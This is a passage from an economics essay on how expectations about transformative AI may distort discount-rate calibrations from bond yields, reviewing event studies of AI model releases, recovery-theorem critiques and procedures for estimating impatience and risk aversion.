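Andrews and Farboodi study model releases from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the labs whose models ranked most consistently near the top of Arena, a leaderboard based on users' comparisons of models' answers. The sample runs from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and includes only major updates to each lab's main models. Two releases came out on the same day, so the sample has 30 dates, 16 of them in 2025.

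Andrews and Farboodi track yields on ordinary Treasury bonds and TIPS from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 trading days after it. They also try a window of 15 trading days each way. The windows start before the release because some outsiders see a model early. For example, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

On average, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after a release. The fall began roughly 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Early access to the model could explain this, but a fall that starts so far ahead could also have unrelated causes.

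Many of the windows overlap. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini came out a day after Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, so their windows share almost every day. Andrews and Farboodi therefore use a regression that treats each day's change in yields as the sum of the effects of all the releases near it. The regression is exact only if every release affects yields in the same way, and they present it as an imperfect solution.

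### Whether the falls could be chance

Yields move every day for many reasons, so a fall of 0.1 points around 30 dates could easily be luck. Andrews and Farboodi use two main tests to check whether it was.

The permutation test replaces the real release dates with random trading days, keeping the same number in each year, and runs the regression again. Andrews and Farboodi repeat this 5,000 times to see how often random dates produce a change as large as the one found with the real dates. The test assumes that, within a year, the timing of releases is unrelated to the bond market and to other releases. The assumption about other releases is doubtful, because a lab may hurry out a model when a rival releases one.

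In their time-shift test, Andrews and Farboodi keep the real calendar of releases, including its clusters, and shift the whole history of yields backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. If releases affect yields, the true alignment should show a larger fall in yields than most of the shifted ones. The test assumes that the bond market behaves in broadly the same way throughout the period. It also needs 199 trading days of data after the last release it includes, so it excludes the eight dates after 7 July 2025, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

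Both tests cover seven Treasury maturities and five TIPS maturities, so one of the 12 results might look unusual by luck. Andrews and Farboodi correct for this by comparing the most extreme of the 12 changes with the most extreme change in each placebo run.

They also sort the releases by whether each one was good or bad news about the speed of AI progress, using Metaculus, where more than 1,900 people have forecast when the first general AI system will arrive. The median forecast moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. The table gives the corrected p-values, each of which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect on yields. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

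| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with an earlier forecast | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with a later forecast | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For all releases together, the 30-day results are not significant after the correction. The 15-day result is significant in the permutation test, but only if we ignore that there were two windows to choose from. Doubling the smaller p-value to account for both windows gives 0.078.

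The evidence is stronger for the 17 releases that brought forecasts forward. With the shorter window, yields also tended to fall more around releases that moved the forecast forward more. The rank correlation is 0.61 for ten-year TIPS, but with the longer window it drops to 0.22 and is no longer significant.

This result also holds up under several checks. GPT-4 came out four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, but the falls remain when Andrews and Farboodi leave out that date or any other single date. Leaving out some combinations of two or three dates does make the result insignificant. The fall at longer maturities remains significant when they control for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news. It also remains significant when they draw the placebo dates from Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or Treasury auctions. The falls also appear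 separately in the data up to the end of 2023, in 2024 and in 2025.

If good news about AI progress lowers yields, bad news should raise them, but yields didn't rise around the other 13 releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases weren't really bad news. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the average probability rose by 0.5 percentage points around the 13 releases and by 1.3 points around the 17. Almost all of that movement dates from 2022 and 2023, however, because the forecast has since stayed above 95%.

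The other difficulty is that TIPS yields fell most at short maturities around the 17 releases. Beliefs about a transformation ten or twenty years away should hardly affect a two-year bond. Investors may have expected AI to affect the economy sooner than that, or the short yields may have responded to something else.

### What the fall would mean in the standard model

Andrews and Farboodi use a simplified form of the pricing equation to infer from the fall in yields how beliefs changed. They assume that AI's lasting effect on growth begins after ten years, so they look at forward rates, which are the rates that today's bonds imply for lending in a future period. If a ten-year loan pays 2% a year and a 20-year loan pays 2.5%, the implied rate for the second decade is about 3%.

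They calculate the TIPS forward rate from year 10 to each later year up to year 20, then compare its average change around releases with its average change around all dates in the period. Lower expected growth or a lower yearly probability of an extreme outcome would reduce all these forward rates equally. Greater uncertainty about lasting growth would affect the longest-horizon rates most. The measured fall was almost the same at every horizon, so uncertainty seems to explain little of it.

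The common fall was 0.098 percentage points per release, and only 1.3% of the placebo results were lower. There are two simple ways to explain it:

- **Growth:** with γ at 2, investors would have to expect 0.098 / 2 = 0.049 percentage points less growth a year.
- **Extreme outcomes:** investors would have to lower the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, meaning extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 percentage points.

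A mixture of the two explanations could also account for the fall in yields. Under the first explanation, working out how much expected growth fell requires a value for γ. If γ is 1.5, as in the numerical example, expected growth fell by 0.065 points, and if γ is 1, it fell by 0.098. A modeller who hopes to estimate γ from interest rates therefore can't also use the release data to learn what investors believe about growth, unless she has a value for γ from another source.

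Andrews and Farboodi compare ordinary Treasuries with TIPS that mature on the same day to test whether extreme outcomes are the whole explanation. A change in the probability of such an outcome would leave the ratio of their prices unchanged, but ordinary Treasuries became more expensive relative to TIPS around the releases, so some other belief must have changed as well. The price change becomes marginally significant at the nine-year maturity and more significant at longer maturities.

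That other belief could be about inflation. If investors came to expect lower inflation, ordinary Treasuries would rise in price relative to TIPS even if nothing else had changed. The test therefore shows that a change in beliefs about extreme outcomes can't account for all the movements in bond prices, but such a change could still be the only cause of the fall in real yields, which a modeller uses to fit ρ.

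Both explanations are also strange given the Metaculus results, because investors would have to respond to faster AI progress by expecting less growth, or by thinking that both catastrophe and unlimited abundance were less likely than before. This is possible, for instance if capable new models turned out to be safer than investors had feared. But Andrews and Farboodi find the implied changes surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible, and they consider other explanations.

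### Why thirty falls don't add up to an AI component

Andrews and Farboodi also multiply their figures by 30. This gives a total fall of 1.47 percentage points in expected yearly growth, or 2.93 points in the yearly probability of an extreme outcome. A modeller would be wrong to treat the second number as a measured AI component of −2.93 points and add it back to the observed rate.

First, the total implies absurd beliefs. Investors could lower a yearly probability by 2.93 points only if it started at 2.93% or higher, which compounds to at least a 59% chance over 30 years. They would have had to believe this in late 2022, when few of them were thinking about AI. Under the growth explanation, the releases would have eliminated almost all of the 1.5% ordinary growth in the numerical example.

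The sum also counts many days more than once. Thirty windows of 60 daily changes make 1,800 changes, but only about 820 trading days passed between the start of the first window and the end of the last. The regression used for the significance tests allows for the overlaps, but the forward-rate calculation behind the 0.098 is a simple average over windows. A sharp fall in yields on one day in February 2025 could enter the total five times, because five releases came out between 30 January and 27 February.

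The calculation measures the change in yields around releases relative to the change around all dates. If gradual learning about AI pushes yields up in ordinary weeks and release weeks alike, the comparison subtracts that rise and so misses it. The calculation also can't show whether yields recovered after the sixth week.

Shorter windows give a much smaller total. The average fall in Christensen and Rudebusch's estimates is 0.28 points, about a tenth of 2.93. They used different releases and a different measure, but a total that changes this much with the method isn't suitable for calibration.

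### If bond buyers don't share in the gains

People can't insure one another against AI, but the standard model assumes they can, so that everyone's consumption rises or falls with total consumption. The economist Caleb Maresca drops this assumption in his 2026 paper, which contains the model of unequal households described on Marginal Revolution.

In this model, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. Those who mainly hold safe bonds gain little from the boom, and their wages may be worth less. They expect to consume less even as total consumption grows, so an extra pound in the future becomes more valuable to them and they accept a lower interest rate. The safe rate falls to near zero in the model's baseline, although the effect on bond yields is muted.

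A little pessimism is enough to produce a fall in yields as large as the one Andrews and Farboodi measured. In the numerical example, with γ at 1.5, the 30-year rate falls by 0.1 percentage points if bond buyers come to see a 0.8% chance that their own consumption will shrink by 2% a year for 30 years instead of growing by 1.5% a year.

If Maresca is right, a fitted ρ is too low, because the modeller mistakes bond buyers' worry about their own incomes for patience.

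There is little direct evidence. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's share price mostly moved no differently around releases than around placebo dates, although a shift of wealth towards shareholders might be expected to show up in share prices. This doesn't refute the model, because its investors also demand a much higher return for holding shares, which lowers share prices. The direction of the bias in ρ also depends on how people expect to get their share of AI, since the race for capital in Maresca's 2025 model biases ρ upwards instead.

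### If the rich save their gains

In Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, AI lowers the interest rate in the long run because its profits go to people who save a lot. Workers in his model spend all their wages, while the owners of capital value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it will buy. Once the economy has settled down, with consumption no longer growing, the interest rate is

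r = ρ / (1 + θW)

where W is the owners' wealth and θ measures how much they enjoy having it. If ρ is 3% and θW is 0.2, the rate is 2.5%. If AI makes the owners richer and θW rises to 0.5, the rate falls to 2%. A modeller who ignored the taste for wealth would read ρ as 2%, one point too low, and would attribute the fall to patience.

Before that, however, the rate rises, because companies have to compete for funds to build new capital. AI doesn't make anyone rich enough to change the long-run rate until companies have built a great deal of it. In the July 2026 version of the paper, excessive optimism about AI starts the investment boom. If investors lose that optimism too early, the boom fails and the economy returns to where it started, without the lower rate.

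This makes Caballero's model a weak explanation for the falls in yields around releases. If a new AI model made the boom more likely, short-term real rates should rise and only distant ones should fall. Andrews and Farboodi find falls at maturities of two years and longer, and among TIPS, the shortest-maturity yields fell most around the releases that brought forecasts forward. Caballero's model is still a useful warning that the bias can change sign, since a ρ fitted during the boom would tend to be too high and one fitted after it too low.

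### If AI makes government debt safer

Kung, Lustig and Paron's *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* explains the falls through the federal budget, without assuming that people became gloomier or more thrifty. It starts from Congressional Budget Office estimates that if productivity grows 0.1 percentage points more slowly each year for a decade, the government loses $572 billion in revenue but saves only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Most spending depends on how many people retire or on what Congress decides, so faster growth raises tax revenue much more than spending.

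Holders of government debt ultimately benefit. Kung, Lustig and Paron calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion, or about 4%, to the value of federal debt, even after allowing for the higher real interest rates that normally come with faster growth. If investors fully accepted this calculation, Treasury yields would fall by about 0.7 percentage points, although the essay later gives 1.01 points for the same scenario.

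The ten-year Treasury yield fell by 0.066 points over three days and 0.09 points over fifteen around 17 AI model releases in an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's sample. On Kung, Lustig and Paron's figures, only about 0.01 points of extra yearly growth would produce a fall of 0.09 points. So a fall of roughly 0.1 points could mean that investors expect growth to be 0.05 points lower, as in Andrews and Farboodi's simple model, or slightly higher, and we can't tell which from the yield alone.

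A fitted ρ would again be too low, but by less if the modeller uses TIPS. Kung, Lustig and Paron attribute about 0.39 of the 1.01 points to lower expected inflation, which doesn't affect a real yield. The rest comes from a smaller reward for holding long bonds and from investors' willingness to pay extra for safe ones.

The premise that investors care about the budget is reasonable. *America's Risky Debt* (Lustig, 2026) describes how Treasuries sell off on bad fiscal news and how investors have become less willing to pay extra for their safety. But Andrews and Farboodi found little sign that the releases made American debt safer. The price of five-year insurance against a US default mostly moved as it did around placebo dates, even though five-year yields fell. If Treasuries had become safer and corporate bonds hadn't, the gap between their yields should have widened on good AI news, but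 it widened around the 13 releases that pushed forecasts back. Andrews and Farboodi treat this second test cautiously because AI news may also change how risky companies are.

Default insurance is an imperfect test too. It pays out if the government fails to pay, but a government in trouble may prefer to let inflation reduce the real value of its debt. Investors could therefore become less worried about inflation without the price of default insurance changing. That could explain a fall in ordinary Treasury yields, but not the fall in TIPS yields, because TIPS payments rise with prices. Kung, Lustig and Paron themselves also raise a political objection. Congress cut taxes in 2001 and 2003 after the surpluses of the late 1990s, and it might give away an AI windfall in the same way.

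### Open models move yields the other way

The four labs in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample kept their leading models closed. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* adds open models from developers such as Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and compares 24 closed releases with 23 open ones. The table shows the change in 30-year yields from 15 trading days before a release to 15 trading days after it, in percentage points relative to trend.

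| | Closed releases | Open releases |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Treasuries | −0.13 to −0.18 | +0.11 to +0.15 |
| TIPS | −0.07 to −0.10 | +0.07 to +0.09 |

When open and closed releases are pooled, the effect on Treasury yields is close to zero and statistically insignificant. The rises around open releases are less certain than the falls around closed ones, especially for TIPS, where the p-values range from 0.08 to 0.19. The difference between open and closed releases is more certain, and Björkegren could not explain it by the models' quality, their distance from the best model at the time, their effect on Metaculus forecasts or whether the developer was Chinese.

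When Andrews and Farboodi expanded their sample to 44 dates by adding Meta and DeepSeek releases, yields still fell around releases that moved forecasts earlier, though the result was less statistically significant. The two papers therefore don't directly contradict each other, but Björkegren's results make it hard to defend a general rule that AI progress lowers yields.

The opposite movements in yields after open and closed model releases also help to choose between the explanations. The two kinds of model use similar technology, so a theory based only on AI's effect on total growth has trouble explaining the difference. This also counts against the explanation that AI makes government debt safer, because growth from open models should bring in taxes too. Maresca's mechanism fits better, since closed models may concentrate the gains among a few companies and their shareholders, while open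 ones may spread them to people who hold bonds. Open models may also lead many more firms to borrow and invest in AI, which would raise rates without any change in beliefs about the distant future. Björkegren considers both possibilities and doesn't claim to have settled the matter.

In a model calibrated to bond yields, closed releases would lower the fitted ρ and open releases would raise it, so the two effects would largely cancel over a period with similar numbers of each.

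### Using the results in a calibration

The AI component of bond yields can be positive even though yields fall around model releases. Suppose investors see a 20% chance of an immediate boom, which adds 0.73 points to the 30-year rate in the numerical example. After a release, they lower the chance to 17.5%. The rate falls by 0.1 points, as in Andrews and Farboodi's data, but the AI component is still +0.63. A modeller who concluded from the fall that AI was holding rates down would raise her fitted value of ρ, when she needs to lower it from 1.13% to the true value of 0.5%.

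Whether the AI component of yields is negative depends on the explanation. It could still be positive if the releases only reduced an earlier fear of extinction or hope of abundance. It is more likely to be negative if bond buyers expect to lose from AI, or if safer government debt lowers rates more than growth usually raises them.

AI also affects yields in ways largely unrelated to release dates. According to Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026), technology companies had raised $250 billion in debt markets by early June 2026. In May, 30-year Treasury yields reached their highest level since 2007, which analysts attributed partly to AI investment, along with inflation and Federal Reserve policy. De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026) argue in *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates* that the long-term bonds companies issue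 to pay for data centres add to the supply of long-term debt that investors have to absorb. Companies borrow throughout the year, so a study of release windows misses most of this effect on yields.

If one release lowered the 30-year rate by 0.098 points and nothing else changed, a modeller who started from the true parameters and solved for ρ would get 0.40% instead of 0.5%, and the tolerated risk would fall from 7.9% to 7.0%. If she solved for γ instead, she would get 1.43 rather than 1.5, and the tolerated risk would rise to 9.4%. These errors are modest, but she can't avoid them by choosing a month away from any release. With 16 release dates in 2025 and reactions lasting at least six weeks, nearly every day that year fell shortly before or after a release.

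To estimate the current AI component of yields from these reactions, she would need to know its size before the first release and how much AI changed yields between releases. If both were zero, Björkegren's pooled results suggest a component near zero today, and Christensen and Rudebusch's suggest about −0.3. Both estimates fall within the range of −0.3 to +1 that is consistent with the level of yields. The release studies are therefore a good reason to run a catastrophe model with a negative component as well as a positive one, but not a reason to drop the positive one.

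## Removing AI expectations from the calibration

A rate of 3.48% is not enough to determine investors' ρ, their γ and their beliefs about AI, because many combinations of the three fit it. The next table gives three combinations for a 30-year bond, with ordinary growth at 1.5%, and the tolerated risk that each implies in the simplified version of Jones's model.

| ρ | γ | Investors' beliefs about AI | How the rate adds up | Tolerated risk |
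|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5 | 20% chance of an immediate boom | 0.5 + 2.25 + 0.73 | 7.9% |
| 0.28% | 1 | 40% chance of extinction within 30 years | 0.28 + 1.5 + 1.70 | 73% |
| 1% | 2 | 2.35% chance that consumption shrinks by 2% a year for 30 years | 1 + 3 − 0.52 | 4.5% |

Rates at other maturities help a little. With the beliefs in the top row, the ten-year rate would be 4.31%, well above the 30-year rate. If the boom could start only in year 20, the ten-year rate would be 2.75%. But to infer a probability from these rates, the modeller has to assume when investors expect the boom.

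### What finance theory says about separating beliefs from preferences

Economists have the same difficulty with stock market crashes. Ross (2015) points out in *The Recovery Theorem* that the chance of a 25% fall in the S&P 500 within a month seems higher when inferred from option prices than from past returns. Investors may expect more crashes than there have been, or they may be willing to pay a lot for protection against them.

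The price of insurance likewise depends on both the probability of a loss and the value of money after it, so the price alone doesn't reveal either one. Suppose a policy that pays £100 if a house burns down costs £2. The owner may think the chance of a fire is 2% and value money the same whether or not there is one. Or she may think the chance is 1% but expect each pound to be worth twice as much to her after a fire.

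Ross found conditions under which prices reveal both numbers. His method is easiest to follow in an economy with only two states, good and bad. Suppose markets sell claims that pay £1 next year if the economy is then in a particular state, at these prices:

| | Pays if next year is good | Pays if next year is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Economy is good today | 85.5p | 11.875p |
| Economy is bad today | 7.6p | 85.5p |

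An extra pound is worth more in the bad state. This raises the price of a claim that pays if the state goes from good to bad, and lowers the price of one that pays if it goes from bad to good. Ross assumes that the value of a pound depends only on the current state, so the two effects cancel when the prices are multiplied. The product depends only on probabilities and impatience.

Let D be the weight people give to wellbeing next year compared with wellbeing today. A claim on staying in the same state costs D times the probability of staying, which is 0.855 in both states. The rest of D, or D − 0.855, is D times the probability of leaving. The round trip therefore gives

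(D − 0.855)² = 0.11875 × 0.076 = 0.009025

The square root is 0.095, so D is 0.95. The probability of staying is 0.855/0.95, or 90%, and an extra pound is worth 1.25 times as much in the bad state as in the good one. With more states, Ross uses matrix algebra to do the same thing.

The method needs an economy that can always return to where it was, and an AI boom would make people permanently richer. Ross himself shows that steady growth is enough to defeat it. In his growth example, market prices depend on three unknowns (average growth, γ and time discounting) but reveal only two combinations of them. With volatility of 20% a year, for instance, these two descriptions of investors imply identical prices for every claim:

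| Average growth | γ | Time discounting | Safe interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3 | 2% | 2% |
| 2% | 2 | 6% | 2% |

Extinction causes a different problem, because no one would be alive to collect on a claim that pays afterwards. Suppose the two-state economy also has a 1% chance of extinction each year, whatever the state. All four prices fall by 1%, so the calculation gives the same probabilities as before but a D of 0.9405 instead of 0.95. The modeller would mistake fear of extinction for impatience, as she would with the Ramsey rule.

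Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman (2014), in *Misspecified Recovery*, make a more general objection. Raising the probability of one future and lowering the value of money in that future to match leaves every price unchanged. Ross's assumptions pick out one set of probabilities, but it need not be the set investors believe. If some shocks to growth are permanent, the calculated probabilities also reflect investors' dislike of long-run risk, so bad futures look more likely than investors think they are. In a widely used model with slow-moving changes in growth, Borovička and colleagues find that the method gives almost the same probabilities as ignoring risk aversion.

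They also describe the reverse of the mistake in AI calibrations. An analyst who sets risk aversion at 1 when it is higher will attribute the difference to beliefs and conclude that investors are more pessimistic than they are. A modeller who fixes risk aversion (γ) and uses the bond market to infer fears about AI could make the same error.

The method has also done badly in practice. Jackwerth and Menner (2020), in *Does the Ross recovery theorem work empirically?*, applied it to the S&P 500 and found that the resulting probabilities did not match later returns and predicted neither returns nor volatility. Adding economically reasonable constraints made the results worse. Two much simpler methods, assuming a standard utility function and using the historical distribution of returns, passed the same tests.

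A modeller therefore needs outside information about either preferences or beliefs. Beliefs are usually inferred from history. If investors' expectations are right on average, past growth shows what they expected, and prices then reveal their preferences. But there has never been an AI boom or an AI catastrophe, so history is little guide to how likely investors think either one is. That leaves four practical procedures.

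### Using rates from before AI mattered

The most direct way to keep beliefs about AI out of the fit is to use interest rates from before investors had such beliefs. The modeller chooses a cut-off date, averages the real yield over several years before it, takes growth forecasts from the same years, and solves for ρ. The advantage is that she doesn't need to know what investors now think about AI.

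Serious forecasts of transformative AI predate the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which is an obvious cut-off for the calibration. Chow and colleagues cite a 2018 survey of 352 AI researchers, whose median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2061. They also cite Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving before 2030 and a median date of 2050. If bond investors had agreed with Cotra, AI could have added up to 1.05 percentage points to the ten-year rate in 2020 and up to 2.3 to the 30-year rate. These figures are upper limits because they assume that an extra pound would be worthless once AI arrived.

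There is little sign that bond investors agreed with her, but a modeller who worries that they did can use bonds that matured well before the expected transformation. A ten-year bond bought in 2012 had matured by the end of 2022, so its buyer had no direct reason to want a different rate because of a transformation expected in 2040. The end of 2019 is also a better cut-off than November 2022, because the pandemic and the response to it disturbed rates in between.

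When this procedure fails, it is typically because the rate is a poor guide to preferences even without AI expectations in it. The American 30-year real rate averaged 0.7% in 2022, and ChatGPT wasn't released until the end of that year. With γ at 1.5 and growth at 1.5%, that rate implies a ρ of −1.55%. Changing γ doesn't help, because whenever the fitted rate is below ordinary growth, the discounted value of the future without AI is infinite. Ageing populations and the demand for safe assets probably explain much of the low rate, and the modeller would have to correct for them first.

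Going further back gives a more usable number, but it depends heavily on the year chosen. The 30-year rate was last as high as it is now, about 2.7%, in the early 2000s. Fitting to that rate gives a ρ of 0.45% if investors expected growth of 1.5%, or −0.3% if they expected 2%, as they might have after the productivity boom of the 1990s.

### Subtracting the AI component

A modeller who wants to use current rates has to estimate how much AI has moved them. She should:

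1. List the AI outcomes that investors consider possible, with a probability and a starting date for each.
2. Put these outcomes into the exact pricing equation, at the maturity of the bond she is using, to get the AI component.
3. Subtract the component from the observed rate, and solve for ρ or γ as usual.

In the numerical example, subtracting 0.73 points for the 20% chance of an immediate boom lowers the rate from 3.48% to 2.75%, and calibrating to that lower rate gives the true ρ of 0.5%.

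Shortcuts at step 2 can ruin the result. The most tempting one is to put investors' average growth forecast into the textbook formula. The average is 3.2%, and the formula then gives

ρ = 3.48% − 1.5 × 3.2% = −1.3%

This is worse than ignoring AI, which would give a ρ of 1.23%. The modeller has subtracted 2.55 points for a belief that added only 0.73, and the tolerated-risk calculation no longer has a finite answer. The standard correction for uncertainty overshoots in the other direction, changing the supposed AI component to −1.35 points and giving a ρ of 2.6% and a tolerated risk of 11.9%.

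The procedure's advantage is that readers can see and replace every assumption. If investors consider only three outcomes possible (normal growth, a boom or extinction), γ hardly affects the AI component, so the modeller can also do the subtraction before choosing γ.

That convenience disappears if investors also think AI might make them poorer. With the earlier combination of a 20% chance of a boom and a 5% chance of lasting decline, the AI component is:

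| γ | AI component of the 30-year rate, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.32 |
| 1.5 | +0.01 |
| 2 | −0.49 |
| 3 | −2.17 |

The chance of a decline matters much more when γ is high, because an extra pound is then much more valuable to people who have become poorer. A modeller who calculates the component with γ at 1.5 and then uses it in a model with γ at 3 would be wrong by more than two points.

Errors in the assumed beliefs are harder to detect. Falls in yields around model releases can't replace step 1, because Andrews and Farboodi offer explanations for them that imply opposite changes in expected growth. The recent rise in rates can't replace it either. Christensen and Rudebusch could not explain the rise, and they warn that this may reflect a short sample, misclassified events or imprecise estimates of the long-run rate. Since no one knows precisely how much to subtract, a modeller would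 do better to try several figures than to rely on one.

### Solving for the parameters inside the model

The modeller can instead include investors' beliefs about AI in the model and fit it to the observed rate, without first subtracting the effect of those beliefs. She guesses a value for ρ or γ, calculates the 30-year rate at which the people in her model would not want to change how much they save, and adjusts the guess until that rate is 3.48%. If she holds γ at 1.5 in the example, she gets a ρ of 0.5%, the same value she gets by subtraction.

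The two procedures differ when the AI component depends on the parameter the modeller is solving for, or when AI changes the economy in ways the simple pricing equation leaves out. For instance, if she includes the competition for shares of AI from Maresca's 2025 model when she fits ρ, she won't mistake the effect of that competition on rates for impatience.

The result is consistent by construction, since the finished model reproduces the rate she started from. But consistency doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Return to investors who see a 20% chance of a boom and a 5% chance of decline. If their ρ is 0.5% and their γ is 1.5, the 30-year rate is 2.76%. Suppose the modeller knows the rate, ρ and the investors' beliefs exactly, and needs only γ. She will find two values that fit:

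| γ | Ordinary growth, in points | AI component, in points | 30-year rate | Tolerated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.25 | +0.01 | 2.76% | 7.9% |
| 3.1 | 4.65 | −2.39 | 2.76% | 0.8% |

A higher γ makes people less willing to save for a future in which they will be richer, but more willing to save for one in which they will be poorer. These effects offset each other between γ = 1.5 and γ = 3.1, so both values fit. A numerical search will stop at whichever it reaches first, so the modeller should run the search from several starting values, or hold γ fixed and solve for ρ, which has only one solution.

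More often, this procedure fails because ρ adjusts to offset any other errors in the model, such as a missing premium for safe bonds or wrong beliefs about AI. An exact fit therefore isn't evidence that the model is right.

Two checks are more informative. The modeller can remove AI from the fitted model and see whether the resulting rate, 2.75% in the example, is plausible for a time before investors thought about AI. She can also compare the model's rates at other maturities with the market's. The beliefs in the example imply a higher real rate at ten years than at 30, but US real yields have recently been higher at 30 years, so she would need a good reason to attribute those beliefs to real investors.

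### Setting ρ and γ without using interest rates

The last option is to take ρ and γ from evidence that doesn't depend on bond investors' beliefs. The modeller chooses studies of decisions like the ones in her model, takes a range of values from them, and uses the interest rate only as a check. Expectations about AI then can't distort the parameters through the bond market. Unfortunately, the estimates from these studies vary much more than the calibrations she is trying to correct.

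Experiments measure impatience directly. In *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences*, Andersen, Harrison, Lau and Rutström (2008) asked Danish adults to choose between smaller payments sooner and larger ones later, and between lotteries. The choices about timing imply a discount rate of about 25% a year if an extra krone is worth the same however much money a person has. The lottery choices showed that an extra krone is worth less to people as they have more, with a γ of about 0.74, and allowing for this lowered the estimated discount rate to about 10%.

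Fear of AI can hardly explain such a high figure, because even a 20% chance of extinction within 30 years reduces the value of a payment due in six months by only about 0.4%. If people discounted their whole future at 10%, they would want a real interest rate of about 11%, several times what safe bonds pay. The experiment may measure how people treat modest sums of cash more than how they plan for old age.

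Studies of saving and borrowing measure how strongly people respond to changes in interest rates, which is 1/γ in the standard formula. Like Hall's 1988 study, they use interest rates, but a constant AI component would have little effect on their results. In *Measuring Intertemporal Substitution*, Havránek (2015) reviewed 2,735 estimates and found that researchers tend not to report small or negative ones. After correcting for this, he put the response at 0.3 to 0.4 in studies of individual households that own assets, which implies a γ of about 3. *Estimating the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution Using Mortgage Notches* (Best, Cloyne, Ilzetzki and Kleven, 2020) uses the jumps in British mortgage rates that occur when a loan passes certain fractions of a home's value. Many borrowers kept their loans just below these points to get the lower rate, but they changed their borrowing only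 modestly relative to the interest they could save. This implies a response of about 0.1, or a γ of about 10.

Evidence from work and risk suggests a lower γ. If extra consumption lost its value very quickly, people would cut their hours sharply after a pay rise, since they would have little use for the money. Chetty (2006), in *A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion*, argued that people don't cut their hours nearly enough for γ to be above 2. Financial markets give less guidance. Ross notes that estimates of risk aversion from market models range from 2 or 3 to 500. Elminejad, Havránek and Irsova (2022), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, corrected such estimates for selective publication and got an average of about 1 in economics research and 2 to 7 in finance. But their sources rely on asset returns, so the corrected estimates don't completely avoid the problem that market data may already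 reflect expectations about AI.

A modeller can also use a survey of specialists. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman, Groom and Nesje, 2018) surveyed about 200 experts on discounting. Their median ρ was 0.5%, their average ρ was 1.1%, and their average γ was 1.35. These are opinions, and some of the experts may have had market rates in mind, but the survey took place well before ChatGPT.

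The next table shows what this disagreement does to the simplified version of Jones's model, with ρ held at 0.5%.

| Source of γ | γ | Tolerated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Elminejad and colleagues, economics research | 1 | 65% |
| Drupp and colleagues, average expert | 1.35 | 12% |
| Chetty, upper limit | 2 | 2.9% |
| Havránek, households that own assets | 3 | 0.9% |
| Best and colleagues, British mortgages | 10 | 0.05% |

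The saving and mortgage studies measure how willing people are to shift consumption over time, not how much they dislike gambles. That is a reason to give more weight to the evidence on risk, and not to treat a γ of 10 as an estimate of risk aversion. Even so, raising γ from 1 to 2 lowers the tolerated risk from 65% to 2.9%, and none of the studies involves a choice as large as the one in the model.

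The interest rate can still rule out some combinations of values. With growth at 1.5%, the experts' average values imply a rate without AI of 1.1% + 1.35 × 1.5% = 3.1%. The American 30-year yield was 2.66% in April 2026, so these values imply a rate at least close to the market's, unlike the Danish values.

The procedures have complementary strengths, so it makes sense to combine them. A modeller can first take a range for γ from evidence outside the bond market, because a single interest rate can't separate γ from ρ. The next step is to specify what investors might believe about AI and solve for ρ inside the model. The modeller can then remove AI from the model and compare the resulting rate with yields from before 2020, allowing for the other reasons those yields were low.

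### What to report

A reader can check a calibration, or redo it with different beliefs, if the modeller reports:

- the bond, its maturity, and the dates over which she averaged its yield
- the forecast of ordinary growth, and when forecasters made it
- which parameter she fitted, and where the other one came from
- the beliefs about AI that she attributes to investors, with the probability, size and starting date of each outcome, and any differences from her own beliefs
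- the rate that the fitted model gives with AI switched off
- the main result for several AI components, including a negative one

The dates and the maturity matter because the AI component can differ from year to year and from bond to bond.

The last item on the list takes only a few extra runs. The next table shows the results for the observed rate of 3.48%, over the range of −0.3 to +1 point that is plausible for the 30-year yield. The modeller either holds γ at 1.5 and solves for ρ, or holds ρ at 0.5% and solves for γ.

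| AI component subtracted, in points | Fitted ρ | Tolerated risk | Fitted γ | Tolerated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1.53% | 11.6% | 2.19 | 2.2% |
| 0 | 1.23% | 11.1% | 1.99 | 3.0% |
| +0.5 | 0.73% | 9.4% | 1.65 | 5.5% |
| +0.73 | 0.5% | 7.9% | 1.5 | 7.9% |
| +1 | 0.23% | 4.8% | 1.32 | 13.5% |

It also helps to report the AI component at which the recommendation changes. Suppose the modeller thinks there is a 5% chance that AI kills everyone. If she solved for ρ, her model favours adopting AI unless the component is close to one point or higher, so uncertainty about investors' beliefs hardly affects her advice. If she solved for γ, her model favours adoption only when the component is above about 0.43 points. That threshold is well inside the plausible range, so her advice would depend on the size of the component, which nobody has measured.

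## Adjusting the calibration when markets misprice AI

A modeller who has worked out what investors believe about AI may think they are wrong. She might see a 20% chance of a boom where they see none, or the other way round. She should then use investors' beliefs to fit ρ and γ, and her own beliefs to run the finished model.

### Whose beliefs belong where

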